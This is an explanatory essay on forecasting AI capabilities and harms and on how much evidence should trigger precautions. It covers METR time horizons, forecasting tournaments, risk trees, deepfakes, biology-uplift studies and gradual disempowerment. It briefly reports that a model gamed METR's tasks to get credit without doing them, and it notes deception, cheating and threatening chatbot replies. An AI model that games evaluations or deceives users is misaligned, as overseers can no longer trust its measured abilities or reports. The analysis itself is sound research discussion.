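For a biased hiring tool, a forecast of a few years is usually enough. For a cyberattack on hospitals, a developer should consider at least the model it is about to release and the next one. Dependence on a few AI companies may take ten or twenty years to become irreversible, so the forecast has to reach that far, and the forecast's value depends heavily on what happens afterwards. Extinction is permanent, but a forecast needs to reach only the arrival of a system that might cause it. Many experts now expect systems that capable within ten years, although the record of AI forecasts is mixed.

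Someone who gives less weight to future people can use the same procedure by adding a discount to the yearly chance of loss. With a 1% yearly discount, a benefit with a 0.1% yearly chance of loss is worth about 91 times its yearly value instead of 1,000 times. Comparing the results with and without the discount shows whether the disagreement about discounting affects the decision, though not whether discounting is right.

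The procedure is less reliable when the chance of loss changes over time. A new regulator may be easy to abolish in its first year and very hard to abolish after fifty years. The procedure also works badly when people can't tell whether an action would help or hurt, because a long duration increases the possible harm as well as the possible benefit. In that case, funding research or keeping the choice open makes more sense than calculating a total.

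The procedure will also miss any harm that nobody has thought of. An official who followed every step for motor cars in 1908 could have spent the whole budget studying the dust they raised. The list for later review offers some protection if someone is responsible for reading it and adding to it. For advanced AI, reviewing the list once a year is probably not enough, and a review before each major release would be better.

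## Forecasting capabilities and the harms they could cause

A company that wants to know whether its AI models will endanger hospitals over the next three years has to make two forecasts. The first is when a model could break into a hospital's computers with little expert help. The second is whether anyone would use the model that way, whether the hospital's defences would hold, and how many patients would suffer if they didn't. People can be right about one forecast and wrong about the other. In 2022, skilled forecasters badly underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics. Before the 2024 elections, many people correctly predicted that almost anyone would be able to fake a politician's voice, but they expected much more damage than researchers have since found.

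Capability is usually easier to forecast than harm, because researchers can test each new model and compare it with earlier ones. Harm depends on how criminals, voters and hospital managers behave, and the worst harms have never happened, so forecasters have no past cases to study.

### Measuring and extending a trend

The simplest way to forecast a capability is to measure how fast it has grown and assume it will keep growing at that rate. For AI agents, the best-known measure is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person.

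METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures an AI model's 50% time horizon. METR pays professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model attempts every task six times. METR then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon, *H*, is the human time at which that chance is 50%. For a task that takes a person time *t*, the predicted odds of success are (*H*/*t*)^*k*, where *k* measures how quickly the model gets worse as tasks get longer.

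An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of about 17.4 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its figures from METR's data file. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so these horizons imply a *k* of about 0.8. The same curve gives this model a 14% chance of success on a task that takes a person 160 hours, or roughly a working month.

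A 14% chance of success would be poor for an employee, but an attacker can keep trying. If ten attempts were independent, at least one would succeed about 79% of the time. In practice, they are far from independent. METR found that on tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating an attempt therefore helps much less than it would if attempts were independent. METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks, so the 14% is only an illustration.

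In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every 196 days over the whole record, and about every 131 days for models released since 2023. On 20 November 2026, it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with longer and more open-ended tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

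### A worked extrapolation

Suppose an official wants to know when AI models will reach a 160-hour horizon. The best models passed 8 hours between November 2025 and February 2026, and a twentyfold increase from there takes about 4.3 doublings. That is 17 months if the horizon doubles every four months, or 30 months if it doubles every seven, so the official would expect such models around the middle of 2027 or the middle of 2028. A horizon of 40 hours, one working week, is 2.3 doublings above 8 hours. The faster rate would have predicted it for about October 2026 and the slower rate for the spring of 2027, and so far the faster rate fits better.

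The year between those two dates is only part of the uncertainty. The table shows how the forecast changes with other assumptions.

| Assumption | Doublings needed | At four months each | At seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 8-hour figure is right, and succeeding half the time is enough | 4.3 | 17 months | 30 months |
| The 8-hour figure is 2.3 times too high | 5.5 | 22 months | 39 months |
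| The model has to succeed 80% of the time | 6.8 | 27 months | 48 months |
| Horizons on real work are 33 times shorter | 9.4 | 37 months | 66 months |

The factor of 2.3 comes from *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026). METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although some times rest on very few attempts and others are guesses. A systematic error in these times as large as the usual difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so METR's data are a better guide to the speed of progress than to its present level. The third row assumes the gap between the time horizons at 50% and 80% reliability stays as wide as it was for Claude Mythos Preview.

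The last row uses a comparison in Naam (2026), *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using data that OpenAI and Google published about their employees' tasks, Naam found that estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's, at 80% success. He also found that the gap is growing, so the table's fixed delay may overstate progress on real work.

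METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers a computer can check, while employees' tasks often depend on earlier conversations and on knowledge that nobody has written down. The right row for a forecast therefore depends on the harm. Breaking into a computer resembles a METR task because the attacker starts from outside and knows at once whether the attack worked, so a forecast about cyberattacks should probably stay close to the upper rows. Taking over the work of a government ministry is much more like the employees' tasks.

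The November update adds evidence about work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI that its researchers could use, and the staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But Faisal reports that METR had rated every model "clearly below the bar" on this task a year earlier and now rates Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". There are too few tasks of this kind to draw a reliable trend yet.

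### What can go wrong with a trend

A steady doubling in task length need not mean steady progress. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does for temperature. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, notes that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI models as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This unevenness matters a great deal for judging whether AI progress is speeding up, but less for predicting when a model will manage a particular kind of task.

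Cheating is a bigger problem for METR's recent results. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model found ways to get credit for tasks without doing them. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. The gap between 11 and 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings, slightly more than the extrapolation from 8 hours to 160.

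Progress may also speed up or slow down. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's help with the research probably accounts for most of the change. If so, each improvement could make the next come sooner, and a straight extrapolation would give dates that are too late. A shortage of chips or money would slow progress and make those dates too early.

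Forecasters who adjust the trend by judgement have been wrong in both directions. In August 2025, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5*, Ryan Greenblatt looked back at arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an 8-hour horizon by then, but this had not happened. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. Seven weeks later a model reached about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours instead. The November update reports a horizon of a working week, or about 40 hours, which is at the edge of her first range and well below her second guess, though METR had changed the tasks in the meantime.

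### Asking experts and forecasters

Surveys can cover questions for which there is no trend to extend, such as when AI will be able to do every job, but small changes in wording can shift the answers by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the dates should have been close. The date for tasks was also 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. Such surveys are evidence that many researchers consider the possibility serious, but weak evidence about the year.

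Forecasting tournaments are meant to improve predictions by rewarding accuracy and making participants explain their reasoning. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and 89 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting ordinary political and economic events. From June to October they answered 172 questions, first alone, then in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's reasoning. The organisers offered prizes for accurate forecasts and for persuasive arguments.

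*The Extinction Tournament* recounts that months of paid argument hardly changed the estimates of either the experts or the superforecasters, though the organisers had hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would produce agreement. At the end, the typical expert gave a 6% chance that humanity would go extinct by 2100, and the typical superforecaster gave 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3% and about 0.4%.

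By September 2025, the outcomes of 38 questions were known, and the institute compared the forecasts with them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. On four measures of AI progress, the experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and the superforecasters 9.7%. The worst miss was on the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. The errors on these four questions are not independent, because an unexpectedly good generation of language models would make all four forecasts wrong at once.

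The forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies other than AI. They expected machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 than the 10,000 tonnes actually removed, and the experts' typical forecast was 60 times too high. The forecasters also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. The fact that the AI forecasts were too low is therefore not a good reason to raise every technology forecast.

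Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But the typical individual did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. The whole group's median forecast was substantially more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend rule, partly because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen. Even so, a company with a good series of measurements should probably start from the trend and ask experts mainly why it might not continue.

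The check also compared people's short-run forecasting accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk, and the correlation was close to zero for every risk. The experts were more accurate about mathematics, but the data don't support concluding that they were therefore more accurate about extinction. Forecasting harm also requires judging how people will use a system, which someone who correctly predicts its capabilities may still get wrong.

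In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks 339 experts in computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy a new set of questions about once a month. Regular surveys with questions that resolve soon can show who is accurate without a three-year wait, and how quickly people change their minds when a new model surprises them. Forecasts about 2100 still can't be scored. This problem will ease somewhat in 2030, when the next large group of tournament questions resolves. One of them asks whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that human-level general AI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the experts 9%.

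### From a capability to a harm

Forecasters can avoid confusing the two forecasts by asking how likely harm would be if a capability existed, as the Forecasting Research Institute did in a study of biological risk published in July 2025. The typical expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but a model had already done so by the time the results came out. The error about timing did not invalidate the conditional estimate, so officials could use the 1.5% figure immediately.

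The 1.5% figure gives little information about how the harm would come about or what would stop it. An analyst needs a risk model for that. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk modelling as building scenarios that lead from a hazard to a harm, then estimating how likely and how severe each one is. It criticises AI companies for publishing mostly capability scores. These scores are inputs to a risk model, but decision-makers need its output, which is a probability together with an amount of damage.

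They borrow two kinds of diagram from older industries. An event tree starts with something that might go wrong and branches at each later step. A fault tree starts with the final disaster and works backwards, showing which causes must all occur and which are alternatives. One of their event trees begins with a company releasing a model that can design very convincing fraudulent emails. Suppose an analyst estimates the following chances for one year, each on the condition that the previous steps have happened:

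1. A capable criminal group adapts the model for attacks: 0.3.
2. The target's security systems fail to detect the new method: 0.2.
3. The attackers get control of equipment in the electricity network: 0.1.
4. The failure spreads into a widespread blackout: 0.05.

Multiplying these gives 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0003, or 3 chances in 10,000. If the blackout would do $100 billion of damage, the expected loss is $30 million a year. Halving any one of the four chances halves the loss. It therefore makes sense to start with whichever is cheapest to halve, which may well be the fourth, even though it has nothing to do with AI.

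The method's weakness is that errors in the factors also multiply. If every factor is three times too low, the true chances are 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.15. Their product is 0.0243, 81 times the original answer, and the expected loss is $2.4 billion. An analyst who is overconfident about the security of electricity networks may well underestimate the chances at several steps.

If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel. Suppose each factor is equally likely to be three times too low or three times too high. All four errors then point the same way only one time in eight, and they cancel completely three times in eight. But the average of all possible answers is 0.0023, nearly eight times the analyst's best guess, because the large underestimates add more to the average than the overestimates take away. Multiplying best guesses therefore tends to understate the expected loss. Touzet and colleagues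 recommend a technique that avoids this mistake, Monte Carlo simulation, in which the analyst gives each step a range and a computer draws thousands of combinations at random.

They also warn against treating steps as independent when they aren't. A group skilled enough to adapt the model is probably better than average at avoiding detection, so the second probability should be estimated for skilled attackers, not attackers in general. Attackers also learn, so a hundred failed attempts affect how they make the next one. A related mistake is losing track of what a probability refers to. If 0.0003 were the chance of a blackout per attempt instead of per year, and there were a thousand independent attempts in a year, the yearly chance of a blackout would be about 26%.

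Touzet and colleagues accept that false precision is a danger in risk models too. Most of the inputs for AI have to come from experts, whose record on AI is mixed. They still prefer numbers because other people can check them. If one analyst gives the third step a probability of 0.1 and another gives it 0.001, they know to investigate that step, whereas they might not notice the disagreement if both wrote "unlikely".

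### Harms missing from the list

A risk model covers only the scenarios that somebody thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. For ministers in 1908, lead poisoning from petrol was in the third group. Estimates based on past losses include only the first group, so they can be much too low. Suppose that AI accidents of a familiar kind happen twice a year and cost $50 million each, or $100 million a year. An imagined catastrophe with a 0.1% yearly chance and a cost of $200 billion adds an expected $200 million a year, so an estimate based only on past losses would miss two-thirds of the total expected loss.

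One proposal for adding catastrophes to the list of anticipated harms uses two teams. The first writes detailed scenarios, and the second, made up of insurance underwriters, estimates how likely each scenario is and what it would cost. Decision-makers then combine the results, and the teams repeat the process. The teams have to be independent because people who have spent weeks writing a frightening scenario are poorly placed to judge how likely it is.

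American insurers already do half of this for terrorism when they estimate the losses a hypothetical attack would cause. A government programme asked them to estimate their losses from a car bomb containing a stated amount of radioactive caesium, set off at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday in September, in a light wind from the southwest. Nothing like it has happened. The detail lets an insurer look up which buildings it covers nearby and how many people work in them.

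Adding detail to a scenario makes it less probable but often more believable. A radioactive bomb at a particular corner on a particular Tuesday is far less likely than one somewhere in America in the next decade. Carpenter and colleagues expect detailed scenarios to restrain exaggerated fears, because an underwriter can find the implausible step. That seems likely for electricity networks, which engineers understand, but less likely for an AI system much more capable than any person, because underwriters have no actuarial tables for such a system. The proposal has no track record yet. Carpenter and colleagues support it with a mathematical model in which adding imagined events to the historical record works better than using history alone, under assumptions about cost that they consider reasonable.

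### Predicted harms and what happened

The elections of 2024 were an unusually clear test of a harm forecast. More than fifty countries voted that year, and AI could produce convincing fake voices and pictures. In January, the World Economic Forum's survey of experts ranked misinformation as the most serious global risk for the next two years. Some of what people feared happened that same month, when thousands of voters in New Hampshire got a phone call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. The Federal Communications Commission later fined the political consultant responsible $6 million.

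The damage from election deepfakes was much smaller than many had predicted. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 cases that the magazine Wired had collected from elections around the world (*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, 2024). Half were not intended to deceive. Journalists in Venezuela, for instance, used AI presenters to read the news so that the government could not arrest them. Most of the deceptive cases would have been cheap to produce without AI, by hiring an actor or putting a false caption on an old photograph. The collection can't include fakes that nobody noticed or that spread in private messages, and it doesn't measure how anyone voted. But it suggests that forecasters were right that fakes would be easy to make and wrong to assume that the difficulty of making them had been what held political liars back. A fault tree would have exposed this assumption by showing ordinary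 fakes as another route to the same result.

For the American midterm elections of November 2026, campaigns and their supporters spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to a count reported by Nieman Lab. Fortune reported in October that more than 70% of 220 political videos made at least partly with AI did not disclose it. Many used AI only to replace stock footage, but one showed a candidate for the Senate in Texas delivering a speech that he never gave. People who predicted in 2023 that AI would fill political advertising were about one election early. The spending figures don't show whether the advertisements deceived enough people to affect a result.

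Researchers have tested the fear that AI could help beginners make biological weapons more directly, by giving some people AI and others only the internet. The results depend heavily on what they measured:

- **Planning, 2024.** A RAND exercise had teams of researchers play the part of hostile groups planning an attack. Access to a language model made "little appreciable difference" to the plans, as Carpenter and colleagues summarise it.
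- **Written answers, 2024.** OpenAI randomly assigned 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students to work with or without GPT-4. On a ten-point scale of accuracy, the model raised the experts' average score by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant.
- **Problems on a computer, 2026.** In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, beginners with language models were about 4.2 times as accurate as those without, with a plausible range of 2.6 to 6.9.
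- **Laboratory work, 2026.** *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* followed 153 beginners in a real laboratory. About 5% of those with AI completed the whole set of core tasks, compared with about 7% of those without. On a typical single task, the best estimate was that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The laboratory trial is the most realistic of the four, and its result is compatible with AI slightly reducing beginners' chances of success or more than doubling them. This range makes it hard for a company to decide whether a model has crossed a danger line, but it is still useful in a risk model. If AI makes the laboratory step between 0.74 and 2.62 times as likely, the final harm becomes more or less likely by the same factor, provided that nothing else changes. The difference between the two 2026 studies also suggests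 that beginners lacked more than just the answers. Participants used models from the middle of 2025, and today's are considerably better, so the trial offers less reassurance about the next release than about those earlier models.

### When a warning prevents the harm

A harm that people prevent leaves the same record as a harm that was never going to happen. The usual example is the year 2000 computer bug. Old programs stored years as two digits, and many engineers expected them to fail when 99 became 00. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. Sceptics concluded that the danger had been exaggerated, and pointed to countries such as Italy that had done much less and also had few problems. Defenders of the spending replied that those countries relied less on old, specially written programs and often used software that foreign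 suppliers had already repaired. Both sides could be partly right, and the low number of failures could not settle the dispute.

If people take precautions after a warning and no harm occurs, that outcome is almost no evidence for or against the person who gave the warning. Suppose that a warning has a 50% chance of being correct. If it is correct, the harm follows 90% of the time when nobody acts, but only 9% of the time when people take precautions. When nobody acts and no harm occurs, the chance that the warning was correct falls from 50% to about 9%. When people take precautions and no harm occurs, it falls only to about 48%.

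This gives bad forecasters an excuse, because anyone whose predicted catastrophe didn't happen can say that the warning prevented it. To make that claim testable, forecasters can publish two numerical forecasts in advance, one assuming people take a stated precaution and one assuming they don't. Afterwards, investigators can compare places that took the precaution with places that didn't, as people tried to do with Italy. They can also look for the steps that would come before the harm. If a company's filters blocked hundreds of serious attempts to plan an attack, the danger was real even though no attack took place. If there were no attempts, the warning looks weaker. For the 2024 elections, this kind of evidence mostly supports the sceptics. Governments and companies took some precautions, but fakes stayed easy to make all year, so it is hard to argue that the precautions prevented a flood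 of them.

### Harms that no single release triggers

Risk models work best when there is an event at the start, such as the release of a model, and another at the end, such as a blackout. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe a harm with neither. They argue that people could lose control of their future through a long series of ordinary decisions to let AI do more, without any AI system rebelling or plotting to take power.

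The argument is that large institutions serve people partly because of laws and votes, and partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and newspapers, films and songs need people to make them. This gives ordinary people some influence even where the formal rules give them little, because they can strike, emigrate or refuse to fight. If AI can do the work more cheaply, institutions that keep using people will tend to lose to those that don't. Institutions will then need people less, and people will lose much of this influence.

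Kulveit and colleagues add that the losses reinforce one another. Companies that earn most of their income from AI can pay for lobbying, which leads to laws that favour more AI. A government that gets its revenue from those companies has less reason to listen to voters who object. Culture produced by AI systems may make the arrangement seem natural. It is therefore not enough to solve the problem in one area, or to make each AI system obey its owner, since the owners are under competitive pressure too.

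Oil-dependent countries are a rough precedent for what could happen when a government no longer needs its people's labour. Their governments can fund themselves without taxing most citizens, and many give those citizens little say. Norway, an important exception, had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and kept them. This supports the view that institutions can survive such a change if they are strong enough beforehand. But Norway is only a partial test, because it still depends on its people for nearly everything except the oil.

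The most questionable claim is that people would let this continue once they saw it happening. Voters who lost their jobs would have strong reasons to act while they could still vote, and AI might help them understand and organise. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that each step would bring real benefits, and that a country that held back might fall behind its rivals. A forecaster can say which way these pressures push, but how far competition would override voters is very uncertain, and historical cases such as oil states are too different to support a probability estimate.

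Ordinary release reviews are almost certain to miss a harm of this kind. Suppose that each new generation of models moves 3% of the remaining important decisions from people to machines. A reviewer who asks whether this release will disempower anyone can truthfully answer no every time. After 50 releases, people would make only about 22% of the important decisions they made at the start. Analysts have to measure the cumulative change, for example by tracking the share of tax revenue that comes from wages, or the share of welfare decisions that an official can still explain and reverse. Each measure gives a series that can be extended like METR's. If wages supply 50% of a government's revenue and the share falls by 2 percentage points a year, it will reach 30% in ten years, whichever models are released. No AI company is well placed to collect these figures, so a statistics office or a parliament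 would have to.

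## Deciding how much evidence to require before acting

In a Forecasting Research Institute study, experts estimated a 1.5% yearly chance of a major human-caused epidemic once AI could match top virologists. An official who receives that estimate has to decide whether it is high enough and well enough supported to justify a costly precaution. Many politicians and researchers would say no because, even if they agree that forecasts are worth making, they think governments should wait for proof before restricting anyone.

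### The evidence dilemma

The "evidence dilemma" that Bengio and colleagues describe has several causes. AI systems change quickly, but evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. Developers have commercial reasons to keep information private. Pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a system will be in the real world.

The evidence is much better for some risks than for others. Researchers have solid data on harm from AI-generated media, for example, but for risks from future capabilities they rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theoretical arguments. If governments required real-world evidence for every risk, they could act only after harm had begun.

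In 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models before releasing them because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Nobody had shown that the models were dangerous, so the companies were in effect requiring evidence of safety. That standard was easier to accept because adding safeguards burdened them much less than withholding the models would have.

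Evidence sometimes emerges for concerns that were once theoretical. In an interview for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". Researchers had since seen early signs of deception and cheating in leading models.

That July, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) restated the dilemma. The forty-member panel, co-chaired by Bengio, called it "serious but not insurmountable". The panel pointed to harder tests in realistic settings, methods for examining a model's internal workings, and continuous measurement after release. But it noted that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. Officials who wait for proof before restricting a company may therefore depend on that company to provide it.

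### The case for waiting

Demands for proof can hold up action on present harms from AI as well as distant ones. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes a wide range of people who want policy to wait for better evidence. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from AI. Several members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models, and Newsom vetoed the bill. Jacob Helberg, an adviser on technology policy, similarly called rules against discrimination by AI "a solution in search of a problem".

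Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers made the case more carefully in 2024, arguing that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal policy". This leaves room for governments to act on weaker evidence when the steps demand little or can be reversed.

Supporters of evidence-based policy have good reasons for caution. A rule based on a poor understanding of a danger may do nothing about it. They want researchers to measure marginal risk, which is the risk AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. For instance, restricting AI would have prevented few of the deceptive election fakes of 2024, because most would have been cheap to make without it. Evidence about each step towards a harm can also lead governments to a better remedy. Controlling sales of the materials needed for biological attacks may prevent them more effectively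 than restricting AI, and would also stop attackers who don't use AI.

Most supporters still want governments to take steps in the meantime. They favour tests before release, more disclosure, incident records, and legal protection for outside researchers who look for flaws. They also acknowledge that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation, and that standards of evidence differ between fields. Health officials usually expect randomised trials or observational data, while economic officials often act on theory and forecasts.

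### How a high standard of proof can favour delay

Casper and his co-authors accept that evidence is essential. But they argue that the available evidence is biased, so a high standard of evidence lets governments neglect some risks much more easily than others.

Part of the bias comes from what companies disclose. In February 2023 users found that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened them. Microsoft patched the problems but never published a report on the decisions that led to them. Other gaps arise because some effects are hard to measure. Researchers can easily spot a model that insults an ethnic group, but have more trouble detecting the subtler associations that remain after its developer trains the insults away. Money may also influence which questions researchers ask, since most academic computer scientists have at some point worked for large technology companies or received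 funding from them.

Experience can also mislead when a disaster has no precedent. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it in 1986, and Casper and colleagues think this record led people to neglect safety warnings. The night before that launch, engineers at the company that made the booster rockets advised against launching in the cold, but they could not prove that the rockets' seals would fail, and NASA went ahead.

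Companies have also demanded proof to gain time. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, helped run its campaign to delay action on smoking. He later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". "Always" is too strong, because people remember cases like tobacco for the real danger involved, and a list of such cases can't show how often a request for more evidence was justified.

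Casper and colleagues also criticise Bommasani's group because five of its seventeen members had not disclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. They should have disclosed those ties, and members of the group have since done so. But the ties don't weaken the argument for good evidence.

### A threshold for action

How much evidence to require depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Let *p* be the probability that a precaution would prevent a harm that would otherwise occur. Let *C* be the loss from taking the precaution when it isn't needed, and *L* the net loss from failing to take it when it is. The table shows what society loses compared with the best choice it could have made.

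| | The harm is coming | The harm is not coming |
|---|---|---|
| **Take the precaution** | 0 | *C* |
| **Do nothing** | *L* | 0 |

Taking the precaution has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*C*, and doing nothing has an expected loss of *pL*. It is better to act when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*C* + *L*) > *C*, so people should act when

*p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*).

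*L* is the cost of the disaster minus the cost of the precaution, because society pays for the precaution even when it turns out to be needed. If a disaster would cost 51 and a precaution costing 1 would prevent it, *L* is 50. With *C* = 1, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%.

Someone who refuses to act below 95% certainty is treating a needless precaution as nineteen times as bad as a missed one. That is sometimes reasonable. The jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, which implies convicting only above a probability of guilt of 10/11, or about 91%. Applying the same standard to a large-scale harm from AI would mean treating an unnecessary safety test as worse than the catastrophe.

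An official deciding on a precaution needs an estimate of how likely the harm is, even a rough one. Scientists' usual test for a finding, statistical significance, does not provide that estimate. For example, OpenAI found that GPT-4 raised biologists' scores by an amount that was not statistically significant. Chance alone could fairly easily have produced a difference of that size, but the model may still have helped.

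The estimate must count only the harm that the precaution could prevent. In the study of epidemics, the experts' estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5% a year, so a precaution aimed at AI could remove at most 1.2 percentage points. If the precaution costs 1 a year, it is not worth taking when *L* is 50, because the threshold is about 2%, but it is worth taking when *L* is 100, because the threshold falls to about 1%.

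Some precautions also fail. If a disaster would cost *H*, and a precaution prevents it with probability *e*, the threshold becomes *C*/(*eH*). In the example with a disaster that costs 51, a precaution that works half the time is worth taking only if *p* is above 3.9%. For one that works a tenth of the time, the threshold is almost 20%. So officials need evidence of the danger and evidence that the precaution works.

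### When people disagree about the loss

For AI, people often disagree more about *L* than about *C*. The threshold changes almost in proportion:

| Net loss *L*, if *C* = 1 | Act if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| 5 | 17% |
| 50 | 2% |
| 500 | 0.2% |
| 5,000 | 0.02% |

Suppose two ministers agree that the chance of a serious cyberattack is 0.5%. One thinks *L* is 50 and opposes the precaution, while the other thinks it is 500 and supports it. Better forecasts won't settle their disagreement unless they move their shared estimate above 2% or below 0.2%. The ministers would learn more from a study of what such an attack would do to hospitals.

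If the two figures for *L* seem equally credible, the ministers should average the losses. The average is 275, which gives a threshold of about 0.36%, so they should act. If they averaged the two thresholds instead, they would get about 1.1% and wrongly do nothing. Averaging the losses assumes that the chance of an attack is the same whichever figure is right.

They could also start from the probability and work out how large the loss must be to justify the precaution. At a probability of 0.5%, the precaution is worthwhile if *L* is more than 199 times *C*. People who can't agree on the cost of a cyberattack may still agree on whether it is more than 199 times the cost of a month's testing.

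*C*, the cost of delay, can be just as controversial. If it is 10 instead of 1, the threshold for an *L* of 50 rises from 2% to 17%. Developers usually know most about *C*, but they have an interest in overstating it.

### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

The formula sets no minimum probability, so any chance above zero will justify the precaution if *L* is large enough. Bostrom's short story *Pascal's Mugging* (2009) illustrates the problem. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises an enormous reward the next day. However little Pascal believes him, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make the exchange look good. An alarmist can likewise justify a precaution against a very unlikely harm by raising the number of future people said to be at stake.

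Larger claims should usually be harder to believe. If each tenfold increase in the claimed loss makes the claim at least ten times less likely to be true, the expected loss, *pL*, stops growing, and claiming a larger loss does not strengthen the case for acting. That seems right for a stranger's promise, but it is less convincing for extinction, because the number of people who could die does not depend on anyone's honesty.

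Many people would prefer to ignore very small probabilities, such as those below one in 100,000. Anyone who uses such a cut-off should apply it to a whole policy rather than to each decision. Otherwise, a thousand releases, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, would all pass, although together they carry a risk of about 0.1%.

Forecasts of catastrophe from AI are mostly far above this range. Even superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction at about 0.4%, and experts put it at 3%. A government can reject these figures as badly supported, but not as too small to consider. The worry about tiny probabilities is more serious for small actions. A single research grant might lower the risk by one in a billion, and someone who funds it for that reason relies heavily on the size of *L*.

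### The precautionary principle

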